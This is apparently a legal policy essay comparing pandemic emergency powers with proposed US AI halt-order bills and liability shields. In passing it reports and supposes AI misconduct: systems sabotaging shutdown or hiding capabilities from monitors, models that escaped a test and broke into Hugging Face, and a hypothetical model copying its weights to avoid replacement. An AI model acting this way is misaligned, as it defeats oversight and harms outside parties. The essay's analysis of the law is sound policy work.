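Many legislatures narrowed emergency powers after the pandemic's first year. In March 2021, New York repealed the extra authority it had given Governor Andrew Cuomo a year earlier. In May, Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution to end an emergency after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and to let the legislature end one without the governor's signature. Kentucky limited many of its governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless the legislature approved more time. The governor won an injunction against the law, but the state's Supreme Court ordered the injunction lifted in August 2021.

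Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened public health powers by September 2021, and a Washington Post analysis in March 2023 found at least 30. Like the old counts of states that adopted the model act, these counts combine very different laws. Some limit how long a governor's emergency can last, while others forbid mask rules or stop local officials from closing a business. A state that requires a legislative vote after 30 days can still take any measure if legislators agree, but a state that bans a measure outright has to change the law before officials can use it, however severe the disease is.

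### Rival model acts

Two newer proposals differ mainly in how much discretion they give the governor. The Uniform Law Commission, a national body of lawyers that drafts legislation for the states, approved its Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act in 2023. The act keeps the governor at the center of the response, and one critic, Diller, argues that it places only weak limits on governors.

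The other comes from opponents of broad executive power. Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings lawsuits for property rights and limited government, drafted the *Emergency Power Limitation Act* (2020). The act would require state and local emergency orders to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public health or safety purpose, and it would give courts a fast procedure for reviewing them. Statewide orders that infringe constitutional rights would expire after a short period unless the legislature ratified them, in a special session if necessary. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators that opposed the 2001 model act, has a model law with the same title.

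The 2001 act lets the governor renew an emergency, and legislators need a majority to stop it. The Pacific Legal Foundation's draft is a much stronger check because the order lapses unless a majority votes to keep it. This difference is especially important in a state where the governor could veto a resolution to end an emergency.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, and colleagues have warned that the new limits will weaken responses to future emergencies. The risk is real because many legislatures meet for only part of the year. A divided legislature might also let a useful order lapse because its members cannot agree on a replacement, or because one party wants the governor to fail. A narrow-tailoring rule could lead courts to block orders issued early in an emergency, before officials can know which places are most dangerous.

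However, this warning applies much more to bans on particular measures and very short deadlines than to legislative votes in general. Georgia's legislators approved their governor's emergency within two days, when delay would have done the most harm. A vote after the first month or two would not have slowed any state's initial response in March 2020, and it would have come when governors knew more about the virus and had time to explain which restrictions they still needed. The 2001 act's 30-day term could provide for such a vote if the legislature, not the governor, had to approve the second renewal.

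## Writing an emergency statute for AI: triggers, duration and review

Congress has never passed a law designed to stop an AI system in an emergency. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls. Two bills introduced in July would create emergency powers specific to AI.

### An export rule used as a recall

On June 12, the AI developer Anthropic received a government letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic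 disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Commerce ended the directive 18 days later (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

The letter did not give details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could not judge who was right because the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes.

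Just Security thinks the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about shipments of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

Export control law was a poor fit for the problem. It restricts products based on who receives them and where, but Commerce was apparently concerned about what Fable 5 could do for anyone who knew the jailbreak, including Americans. The directive formally applied to foreigners, but in practice it pulled a commercial product from the whole market.

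Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the government relied on powers not designed for advanced AI and gave the company no due process, but he leaves open whether the decision was wise. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Officials who believe a danger is real will naturally use whatever law they have, as they did with the quarantine statutes in 2020, which is a good reason to give them a better law for AI.

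### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on July 23. Lieu argued that the June directive had left officials with no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with effects around the world. His bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue halt orders to stop, suspend or slow the training or operation of an AI system.

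The July 13 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and could therefore widen or narrow the power considerably.

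Covered companies would have to keep a working way to shut down their systems and cut off users. They would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
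- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario."

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." (In red-teaming, testers attack a system or provoke it to find its weaknesses.)

The trigger requires an incident to have occurred, but only one of the four kinds requires any harm. The loss-of-control category could be very broad, because its examples follow the word "including" and a lawyer could argue that they don't limit it. The examples are serious, such as a system that gains unauthorized access to its own model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). But under the broad reading, a customer-service system that gave forbidden refunds to please complaining customers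 might also qualify.

The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would decide whether an incident had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto. The resulting order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, end all user access, stop the system from answering requests or shut it down. The list of permitted actions does not include training, but it is not exhaustive.

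Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review.

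If the Secretary issued an order on June 1, the company would have until June 3 to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington by July 31, 60 days after the order. The draft sets no deadline or special standard for the court's decision.

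Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At that rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe that much in 25 days. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

The draft sets no end date for orders. It also doesn't require the Secretary to review them periodically or lift them when the danger passes. After the 48-hour and 60-day deadlines, a company that had fixed the problem would have no statutory procedure for getting the order lifted.

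### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, mainly covers safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock's summary of that draft's main safety provisions does not mention emergency orders, so the sponsors apparently added them to the bill in July.

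Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a "frontier model" that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Section 8 has no revenue threshold, so it could reach a well-funded startup with no revenue.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so the "imminent" condition is less demanding than it may sound. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

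These definitions require the risk to be present or impending but do not say how soon the harm must follow. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might present a catastrophic risk today, so the Secretary could act on test results before any incident. A developer could object that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and that Congress must have wanted some urgency in a section about emergency orders. Courts usually follow a statute's own definition over a word's ordinary meaning, but the sponsors could avoid the argument by stating how likely and how near the harm must be.

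The bill has much better procedures than H.R. 9917. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to wait. If the Secretary served the order on March 1, the developer could apply for a hearing until March 11. If it applied on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10 and would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence for the order. The order would lapse on April 15 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one.

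A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only with a new written finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal." Section 319 does not require fresh evidence for renewal. Every order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once they were met. CDC's Ebola entry ban set no such criteria for Uganda. Congress would get a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

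Until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could hear only constitutional challenges, so a company could be shut down for 45 days before a judge considered any other objection. By contrast, someone quarantined under the model state act would ordinarily get a hearing within 15 days. A federal trial court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

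Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems to be a response to the events of June, but Commerce could probably still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival government. The clause could undercut the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) if Congress passed both, because another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to Section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not.

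### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted the bill passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could join a larger package for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

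The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety disclosures and incident reports. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a version that would preempt only weaker state laws, but had not released the bill text a week later.

### H.R. 9917 beside the pandemic laws

| | H.R. 9917, July 13 draft | Section 319 | Stafford Act | PREP Act | Model state act |
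|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | A disease presents an emergency, or one "otherwise exists" | An emergency or major disaster, usually after a governor's request | An emergency, or a credible risk of a future one | An outbreak or imminent threat, with a high probability of serious harm |
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | HHS Secretary | President | HHS Secretary | Governor |
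| Duration | No end date | 90 days | No end date for the declaration | Set by the Secretary | 30 days |
| Renewal | Not needed | Unlimited, on the same or new facts | Not needed | By amendment at any time | Unlimited 30-day terms, under the same standards |
| Notice to the legislature | Report on each order, with no deadline | Within 48 hours | Report if aid for one emergency exceeds $5 million | Reasons within 30 days | Legislature can vote to end the emergency |
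| Court review | Appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | No special procedure | No special procedure | Barred | Hearings for people in isolation or quarantine |

H.R. 9917 has the most restrictive trigger in one respect, because it is the only law in the table that neither allows action before an event has fully developed nor lets the official judge what counts as an emergency. Among the laws in the table that restrict what people may do, it also has the loosest time limit. The Stafford Act also has no end date, but a disaster declaration that nobody remembers to end does not force businesses to close.

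These features fit together poorly. A power that officials can use only after an incident should rest on fairly good evidence, and the law could reasonably require officials to review that evidence after a month or two. An open-ended order would be easier to defend if a company could have it reconsidered whenever its system changed.

Section 319 and the Stafford Act are imperfect comparisons because they mainly release money or relax rules, while a halt order stops a particular company's product. CDC's No Sail Order is closer to a halt order, but unlike an order under H.R. 9917, it had an end date.

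### Test case: the Hugging Face intrusion

Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to that disclosure. It is not clear that the bill would have covered the break-in.

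OpenAI said the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to find and exploit security weaknesses, according to a Roll Call report cited by Broadband Breakfast. If the whole episode counts as "structured testing," it was not a covered incident, and the Secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to stop even while its models were attacking another company.

A more sensible reading is that the exclusion could have stopped applying when the models left the test environment. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" that simulates real conditions, and another company's live servers are neither controlled nor simulated. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing," which the draft does not define, so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running.

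Another difficulty is that the models may have been pursuing an intended goal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system did what it was directed to do. If the goal was to exploit weaknesses, only the target was unintended. The Secretary could answer that OpenAI never intended an attack on a real company, but would have to make that argument during an emergency.

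Broadband Breakfast also questions whether the bill covers a model that OpenAI had not released. The draft defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing, while the definition of a covered company requires that the company offer such a system to others. OpenAI might therefore qualify through its public models, and the unreleased model would count because its computing cost enough, though the wording is loose enough to dispute this.

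Congress could fix most of this by excluding tests only while the system and its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to study it, and an emergency order after every alarming result would discourage them from looking for it. This reason for the exclusion no longer applies once the system reaches someone who never agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act would handle the case more easily because it covers internal use and its definition of catastrophic risk has no exception for testing. OpenAI would also have had to report a loss of control within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred. But the Secretary would still have to find a foreseeable risk of harm far greater than that from one break-in, and might need several days to decide whether the models could cause such harm.

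### Test case: danger before harm

Suppose a company is halfway through training a new model. In a sealed test, the model designs a working attack on the control systems of an electricity grid. In another, it tries to copy its own weights after learning the testers plan to replace it. Nobody has been hurt, and the company intends to keep training for six more weeks.

Under H.R. 9917 the Secretary could not act, because all the evidence comes from structured testing. If the model had disabled a monitor during ordinary training instead, that would count as an incident even though it harmed no one. A careful company that finds the danger through testing could therefore legally continue, while a less careful one that notices it by accident could receive an order.

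The FRONTIER Act is better suited to this case because the Secretary could suspend development after a preliminary determination. The largest developers would also have a licensed outside auditor, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Even this bill may not cover models still in training. To count as a frontier model, a model must have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce." A half-trained model may not have reached that threshold, and the company could deny that it had used the model in commerce. The sponsors clearly meant to cover development, since Section 8 mentions it repeatedly, so they should define a model still in training by the computing power its developer plans to use.

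An order based on early test results might stop a harmless and valuable model, because those results can mislead. But a short pause in training is easier to reverse than a shutdown of a product that hospitals and banks already use, so Congress could accept weaker evidence for a brief halt to training than for a long halt to a public service.

### From pandemic law to AI law

The case for borrowing from pandemic law can be put as an argument with four premises:

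1. Some AI emergencies will develop too quickly for Congress to write a law after they begin.
2. Lawmakers can describe such an emergency in advance well enough for an official to recognize it.
3. An order to AI companies can substantially reduce the danger.
4. Limits written in advance will restrain the officials who use the power.

If all four are true, Congress should create a standby power for AI before it needs one.

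Congress may be too slow to respond to an AI emergency. It took weeks to pass its first COVID-19 relief act, and a dangerous model could spread widely in that time. But Commerce acted quickly in June without a new law, so that episode is a stronger argument for a fair procedure than for faster powers.

A halt order can also come too late to be useful. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use H.R. 9917 immediately to stop a computer intrusion. An outbreak usually gives officials days or weeks, but a software attack may be over before the Secretary has finished consulting two other officials. An order could still prevent a second attack. In the first hours, though, the bill's duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism is more useful, because a company can use the mechanism without waiting for the government.

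Describing the emergency in advance is harder for AI than for disease. The model state act was drafted with anthrax and smallpox in mind, yet its definition fitted COVID-19 because new epidemics resemble old ones in important ways. AI has no comparable history. Deaths and financial losses are clear measures, but they come late. Tests of what a model can do give earlier evidence, but it is open to dispute. For example, Anthropic and the government evidently disagreed about how much a single jailbreak mattered.

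The regulated company also controls most of the evidence. Doctors and laboratories across the country can detect a new virus, and most have no reason to hide it. An unreleased model may be known only to the people who built it, and their employer loses money if officials halt it. A trigger is of little use if the Secretary never learns the facts that would meet it. The FRONTIER Act's auditors and 72-hour reports deal with this problem much better than the 15-day reports in H.R. 9917.

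An order to AI companies has a large advantage over an order against an epidemic because it needs to reach far fewer parties. Only a few companies can spend more than $100 million on computing power for one system, while a disease spreads through millions of people. CDC had the same advantage with cruise lines because its orders applied to a small number of companies.

Foreign developers weaken this advantage. Neither bill limits its definitions to American companies, so both might cover a foreign firm that sells to Americans, but a US court would struggle to stop that firm from training a model abroad. Cruise ships posed less risk to American ports once they moved to foreign waters, but an AI system running overseas can still reach American computers through the internet. A halt order could also give foreign competitors time to catch up. That risk makes agreements with other governments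 valuable, but it does not justify ignoring a serious danger at home.

Copied weights are a more serious problem. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computing power can run it, so a developer that has published the weights or lost control of them cannot recall the model by turning off its own servers. An order under the FRONTIER Act also covers modified versions of the halted model and later models trained on it, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. H.R. 9917 generally would not cover a developer that only gives its weights away, since it applies to companies that earn large revenues from their systems.

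Orders are therefore most likely to reduce danger before a model is released, when one company has the only copy. But H.R. 9917 gives the Secretary the least power at that stage.

A halt order is fairer to an AI developer than a pandemic closure is to a restaurant owner, because the developer chose to build the system that officials want to stop, while the restaurant owner did not create the virus. The model state act draws a similar distinction by denying immunity to private helpers whose own conduct contributed to the emergency. A developer can therefore reasonably be expected to bear more of the cost of a halt than a restaurant owner should bear for a closure.

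But the same difference also lets officials target a particular company. CDC's order covered every large cruise ship in US waters, while the June directive covered one developer. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. That doesn't prove a political motive, since the government may have known of a danger specific to Fable 5. The motive would have been easier to judge if the government had published its reasons.

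Thierer objects more broadly that officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power or create new problems with it. This concern is justified, since the expulsions under Section 362 show that officials can use an emergency power for something other than its purpose. But they already have export controls, which they used in secret against Anthropic. A statute would increase the opportunity for abuse if it only added another power, but a narrow one that replaced those controls in AI emergencies could reduce it.

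Time limits may also work differently for AI. Ending the COVID-19 emergency meant taking benefits away from people, which made renewal the easy choice. Ending a halt order would give a product back to its users, so officials would face pressure to lift it, perhaps too soon. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June. A small developer with few customers would have much less support, and an order against it could last for years with little attention. An expiry date would matter most to that developer, because the Secretary would have to justify the order again or let it end.

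## Protecting AI developers and cloud providers that obey a halt order

A company that obeys a halt order avoids government penalties, but people who relied on the halted system may still sue it. The July 2026 text of H.R. 9917 would penalize companies that defy an order, but it would not give immunity to those that comply or compensate anyone the shutdown harms. A company's good-faith efforts to comply would count only toward reducing a penalty. Broadband Breakfast's November 26 report on the bill mentioned no later version.

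This omission matters more for people who have no contract with the company, such as hospital patients, than for most business customers, whose contracts probably already excuse the company.

### Who could lose from a shutdown

Business customers would mostly lose money. A bank might have to check for fraud by hand, and a software company might have nothing to sell if its product runs on the halted model.

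Shutting down an AI system at a hospital or utility could injure someone. When Senator Rand Paul blocked a different kill-switch bill in September, he asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Cloud providers rent computers to many customers at once. A provider that switches off shared equipment to obey a halt order could therefore cut off businesses that never used the halted model and have no connection to its developer.

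Shareholders would lose money if the developer's share price fell, but a lawful order would not by itself give them a claim. They could sue executives who had hidden the danger that led to the order. A law that protects companies for obeying the order need not block that lawsuit, because it would concern what the company said before the shutdown.

### What contract and negligence law already excuse

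Many commercial contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. These clauses often list government orders among such events. Cloud contracts also commonly cap damages and compensate customers for downtime with credits against future bills, so a customer that lost millions in an outage might recover very little even if no halt order caused it.

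Customers can negotiate different terms. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava says some companies already want contracts that let them stop a vendor's AI system themselves. The same contracts could specify who pays when the government stops it.

If the contract doesn't mention government orders, the company can rely on commercial impracticability, a doctrine that excuses performance after certain unexpected events. The Uniform Commercial Code, which states have adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller who complies in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. The seller must notify its buyers promptly and divide any remaining supply fairly. Access to an AI model is usually a service, but courts apply a similar common-law rule to services.

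The common-law rule does not help a party whose own fault made performance impracticable. A developer that carelessly let a model escape could therefore struggle to use the rule against customers. A cloud provider that only rented computers to the developer would have a much better defense.

None of these contract rules binds an injured patient who never signed the contract. The patient could sue for negligence but would have to show that the company owed a duty of care to people outside its contracts. New York's highest court took a narrow view of that duty in 1985. It held that a man who fell on dark stairs in his apartment building during the 1977 blackout could not sue Consolidated Edison, even though the utility had been grossly negligent, because its contract for lighting the stairs was with his landlord. Courts in other states might be more generous to a patient.

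The company could also argue that obeying a federal order was reasonable, and that state law cannot punish it for doing what federal law required. That is a strong argument if the order left the company no choice, but the company might have to spend years in court before winning.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other business. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the Trump administration used it 18 times in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments.

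A supplier that puts a government order first may have to break a promise to another customer. The Act therefore protects the supplier from damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid (50 U.S.C. 4557, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). Without this protection, a company would have to decide whether an order was lawful before obeying it, causing the delay that emergency laws are meant to prevent.

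AdvaMed's *Summary of Selected Provisions of DPA* (2020), which a law firm prepared for medical device makers, calls the protection in section 4557 "limited." The section covers only orders issued under the Defense Production Act. H.R. 9917 would amend the Homeland Security Act instead, so a company that obeyed a halt order under the bill could not use section 4557. Anthropic could not have used it either if the June directive was based on export control law, as seems likely.

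Section 4557 also doesn't require the government to pay anyone. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, for a settlement with veterans. The Court held that the section gives companies a defense against lawsuits but doesn't entitle them to reimbursement if they pay a claim.

A President might try to use the Act itself to halt an AI system. CSET suggests that the Act's power to allocate resources might suit an emergency, such as a sudden AI breakthrough by another country. Its proposal is about supplying and directing American AI resources, so applying it to a halt is an inference. A President could argue that taking computing power away from a dangerous developer is a way of allocating it. The developer could answer that Congress meant the power for directing scarce resources toward defense, and that the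 President was really banning a product. Even if the developer won, section 4557 should protect a cloud provider that had obeyed the order before the ruling.

eCFR's *Protection against claims*, an Energy Department rule, gives power companies a similar protection. If a power company cut electricity to a data center because an order under the department's rules required it, the data center's customers probably could not recover damages from the company.

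### Three protections called a liability shield

A proposed AI "liability shield" can mean immunity for obeying an order, for stopping voluntarily, or for harm that the AI system caused. Suppose the government had responded to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 by ordering OpenAI to shut down the models responsible, and that paying customers had also been using them. Immunity for obeying the order would have stopped those customers from suing over lost access. If OpenAI had shut the models down an hour before the order, it would have needed immunity for stopping voluntarily. Only immunity for harm would have stopped Hugging Face from suing over the break-in itself.

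#### Stopping without an order

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the bill that Paul blocked, would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. A company that used the switch would have no government order to cite, so it would have to rely on its contracts or show that the danger excused the shutdown.

There is a good case for some legal protection for companies that stop their own models before the government orders them to. A company can act long before an official finishes the required consultations, but fear of lawsuits might make it wait for an order. However, broad immunity would also let a company abandon an unprofitable service, or cut off a competitor that depended on its model, and claim it had done so for safety. Congress could limit the immunity to the first 72 hours and require the company to have a reasonable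 basis for its decision and report its reasons to the government immediately.

Informal requests from officials fall between an order and a voluntary stop. In 1976 the Fifth Circuit held that an aircraft maker could be excused for late deliveries to Eastern Air Lines, even where officials had only asked it informally to put military orders first. That ruling suggests a company could sometimes use official pressure as a defense. But people can easily misremember a phone call, so under an AI law, a request should carry immunity only if officials confirm it in writing.

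If several developers agree to stop together, they may also face antitrust claims, because competitors generally cannot agree to withdraw their products. The Defense Production Act gives antitrust immunity only for certain voluntary agreements, which the President can approve after finding a possible direct threat to national defense. Congress could create a similar exception for a joint AI pause, with a short time limit.

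#### Harm from the AI system

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act would protect AI developers from many lawsuits if they disclosed how their systems worked, according to NBC News. Professionals who used the systems, such as doctors and lawyers, would remain responsible for their own errors. Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity. The bill does not address halting a dangerous model, although people could easily describe both it and a halt-order law as liability protection for AI developers.

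A federal ban on state AI rules could have a similar effect without mentioning immunity. A Senate Commerce Committee document argued that one such proposal would block wrongful-death suits over self-driving cars and medical AI, because the Supreme Court has treated ordinary liability law as a form of regulation.

Other members of Congress want more liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue over hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A law could protect companies for obeying halt orders without conflicting with either bill, but immunity for the hacking itself would defeat the bills' purpose.

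### What the PREP Act supports

The PREP Act gives immunity from liability to people who make and use products to counter a threat. In an AI emergency, the AI system is the threat and shutting it down is the countermeasure, so the closest equivalent of the vaccinator is the engineer who switches the system off. Immunity for harm that the system caused would be more like protecting a laboratory that had carelessly released a virus.

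The PREP Act is a better precedent for protecting an AI system that the government asked a company to deploy during a crisis, for example to repair software under attack, than for giving AI developers general immunity. A PREP Act declaration covers only listed products for a particular threat, and people they injure can apply to a compensation fund. General immunity for AI developers would cover ordinary commercial products before any emergency began. Supporters of broader immunity could reply that Congress wanted vaccines enough to protect manufacturers even when their products injure people, and that it might want advanced AI just as much.

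Even immunity for obeying a halt order is harder to justify than immunity for vaccine makers. A vaccine maker can refuse to take part, so the government may need to offer it an incentive, whereas a company that refuses to obey a halt order faces large penalties. The better arguments for protecting the company are that it should not pay damages for following the law, and that fear of those damages could lead it to delay or read the order too narrowly. Section 4557 deals with the same problem and is a better model than the PREP Act.

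### A cloud provider and a hospital

Suppose the Secretary orders a cloud provider to suspend a cluster of computers on which a developer runs a dangerous model. The provider complies within an hour. A hospital rents part of the same cluster for software that warns nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software stops working, the nurses miss the signs in one patient, and he loses a leg. The hospital also spends $400,000 on extra staff. The provider could not have separated the hospital's software from the model in time.

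H.R. 9917 might not authorize this order. A provider that sells access to the model might meet the bill's definition of a covered company, but one that only rents out computers might not. The example therefore assumes that Congress has extended the power to cloud providers.

The narrow shield in the table protects anyone who carries out an order, but only for losses caused by what the order required. The PREP-style shield protects the provider, the developer and the hospital from all claims related to the shutdown except those of willful misconduct. The results in the table are inferences from general contract and negligence law and the PREP Act, not rulings about AI.

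| Claim | No shield | Narrow shield | PREP-style shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sues provider for $400,000 | Probably fails because of the contract and the order | Fails | Fails |
| Patient sues provider | Probably fails, perhaps after a long lawsuit | Fails early | Fails early |
| Patient sues hospital for having no backup procedure | Can proceed | Can proceed | Fails |
| Patient sues developer for creating the danger | Can proceed, but duty and causation are hard to prove | Same as with no shield | Fails |

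The narrow shield changes little for the hospital, which would probably lose its claim against the provider anyway. It mainly spares the provider a long dispute with the patient. The patient can still sue the hospital if it had no plan for a software failure, which is probably his best claim. Under the PREP-style shield, he could recover only from a compensation fund, if Congress had created and funded one.

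Now suppose the provider switched off the whole building because that was easier than finding the right cluster, and the hospital's software was on a different floor. The order did not require this, so without a shield the hospital and the patient would both have stronger claims, though the contract might still cap the hospital's damages. The narrow shield would allow both claims, but the PREP-style shield would block them because haste and carelessness are not willful misconduct. This is the strongest reason to prefer the narrow version, since the law should discourage providers from cutting off hospitals unnecessarily.

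### Drafting a narrow shield

Immunity should cover everyone who has to carry out the order. If the Secretary sends it only to the developer, the developer may have to ask its cloud provider to switch off the computers. A badly drafted law would treat the provider as following a customer's request and give it no immunity. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also bind people who knowingly act with the developer, which might include a provider that knew about the order. Congress should state that a contractor or cloud provider is protected once it receives a copy of the order.

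A good-faith condition is sensible, but it needs a clear definition. A provider should not have to verify the government's evidence. It should lose protection if it gave officials false information that led to the order, or used the order as an excuse to drop a customer it no longer wanted. Requiring reasonable care in every respect would go too far, because the provider would have to litigate the negligence claim the shield was meant to prevent.

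An order that only told a company to "contain the incident" would lead to disputes over what it required and whether the company had done more than it had to. The law should require the Secretary to name the system, the accounts or equipment affected, and any services that must stay on. A company that was unsure could ask for written instructions, and its legal protection would cover whatever the official confirmed.

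H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules on shutdown capability. The rules could require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system, as Anadolu Agency notes. Congress could also make the shield conditional on giving users the warning that the bill already requires, since a hospital with even 20 minutes' notice could assign extra nurses.

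The law should preserve claims about conduct before the order, including claims from people the AI system injured. But a business customer could argue that its losses from the halt also came from the developer's earlier carelessness, because careful training would have made the order unnecessary. If courts accepted that argument, the shield would give little protection to a developer whose mistake had caused the emergency, but if they rejected it, the developer would escape part of the cost of its mistake. A reasonable compromise would preserve claims for death and physical injury and leave business losses to the contract, which companies can negotiate in advance.

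Immunity should be permanent for actions taken while the order was in force, as it is under the PREP Act for products people have already used. It should not protect a provider that leaves a hospital offline for a week after the Secretary lifts the order, although engineers may need a day or two to restart a system safely. Because orders under H.R. 9917 have no end date, adding immunity to the bill as it stands would give companies an open-ended excuse for not restoring service.

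### Who should compensate an injured patient

A liability shield for the provider leaves the injured patient with less money unless someone else pays. There is a good case for the government to pay, because it chose to issue the order for the public's benefit. Paying for injuries would also give officials a reason to check which services an order would interrupt.

But taxpayers should not have to cover a developer's negligence. The 1976 swine flu law let the government pay injured people and then recover its costs from negligent manufacturers. An AI fund could pay patients and recover the money from negligent developers in the same way. A small annual levy on covered companies could keep money in the fund, much as a tax on vaccines finances the program for routine vaccine injuries. Congress should also avoid the one-year deadline and lack of court appeals that have kept people from getting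 help after COVID-19 vaccination.

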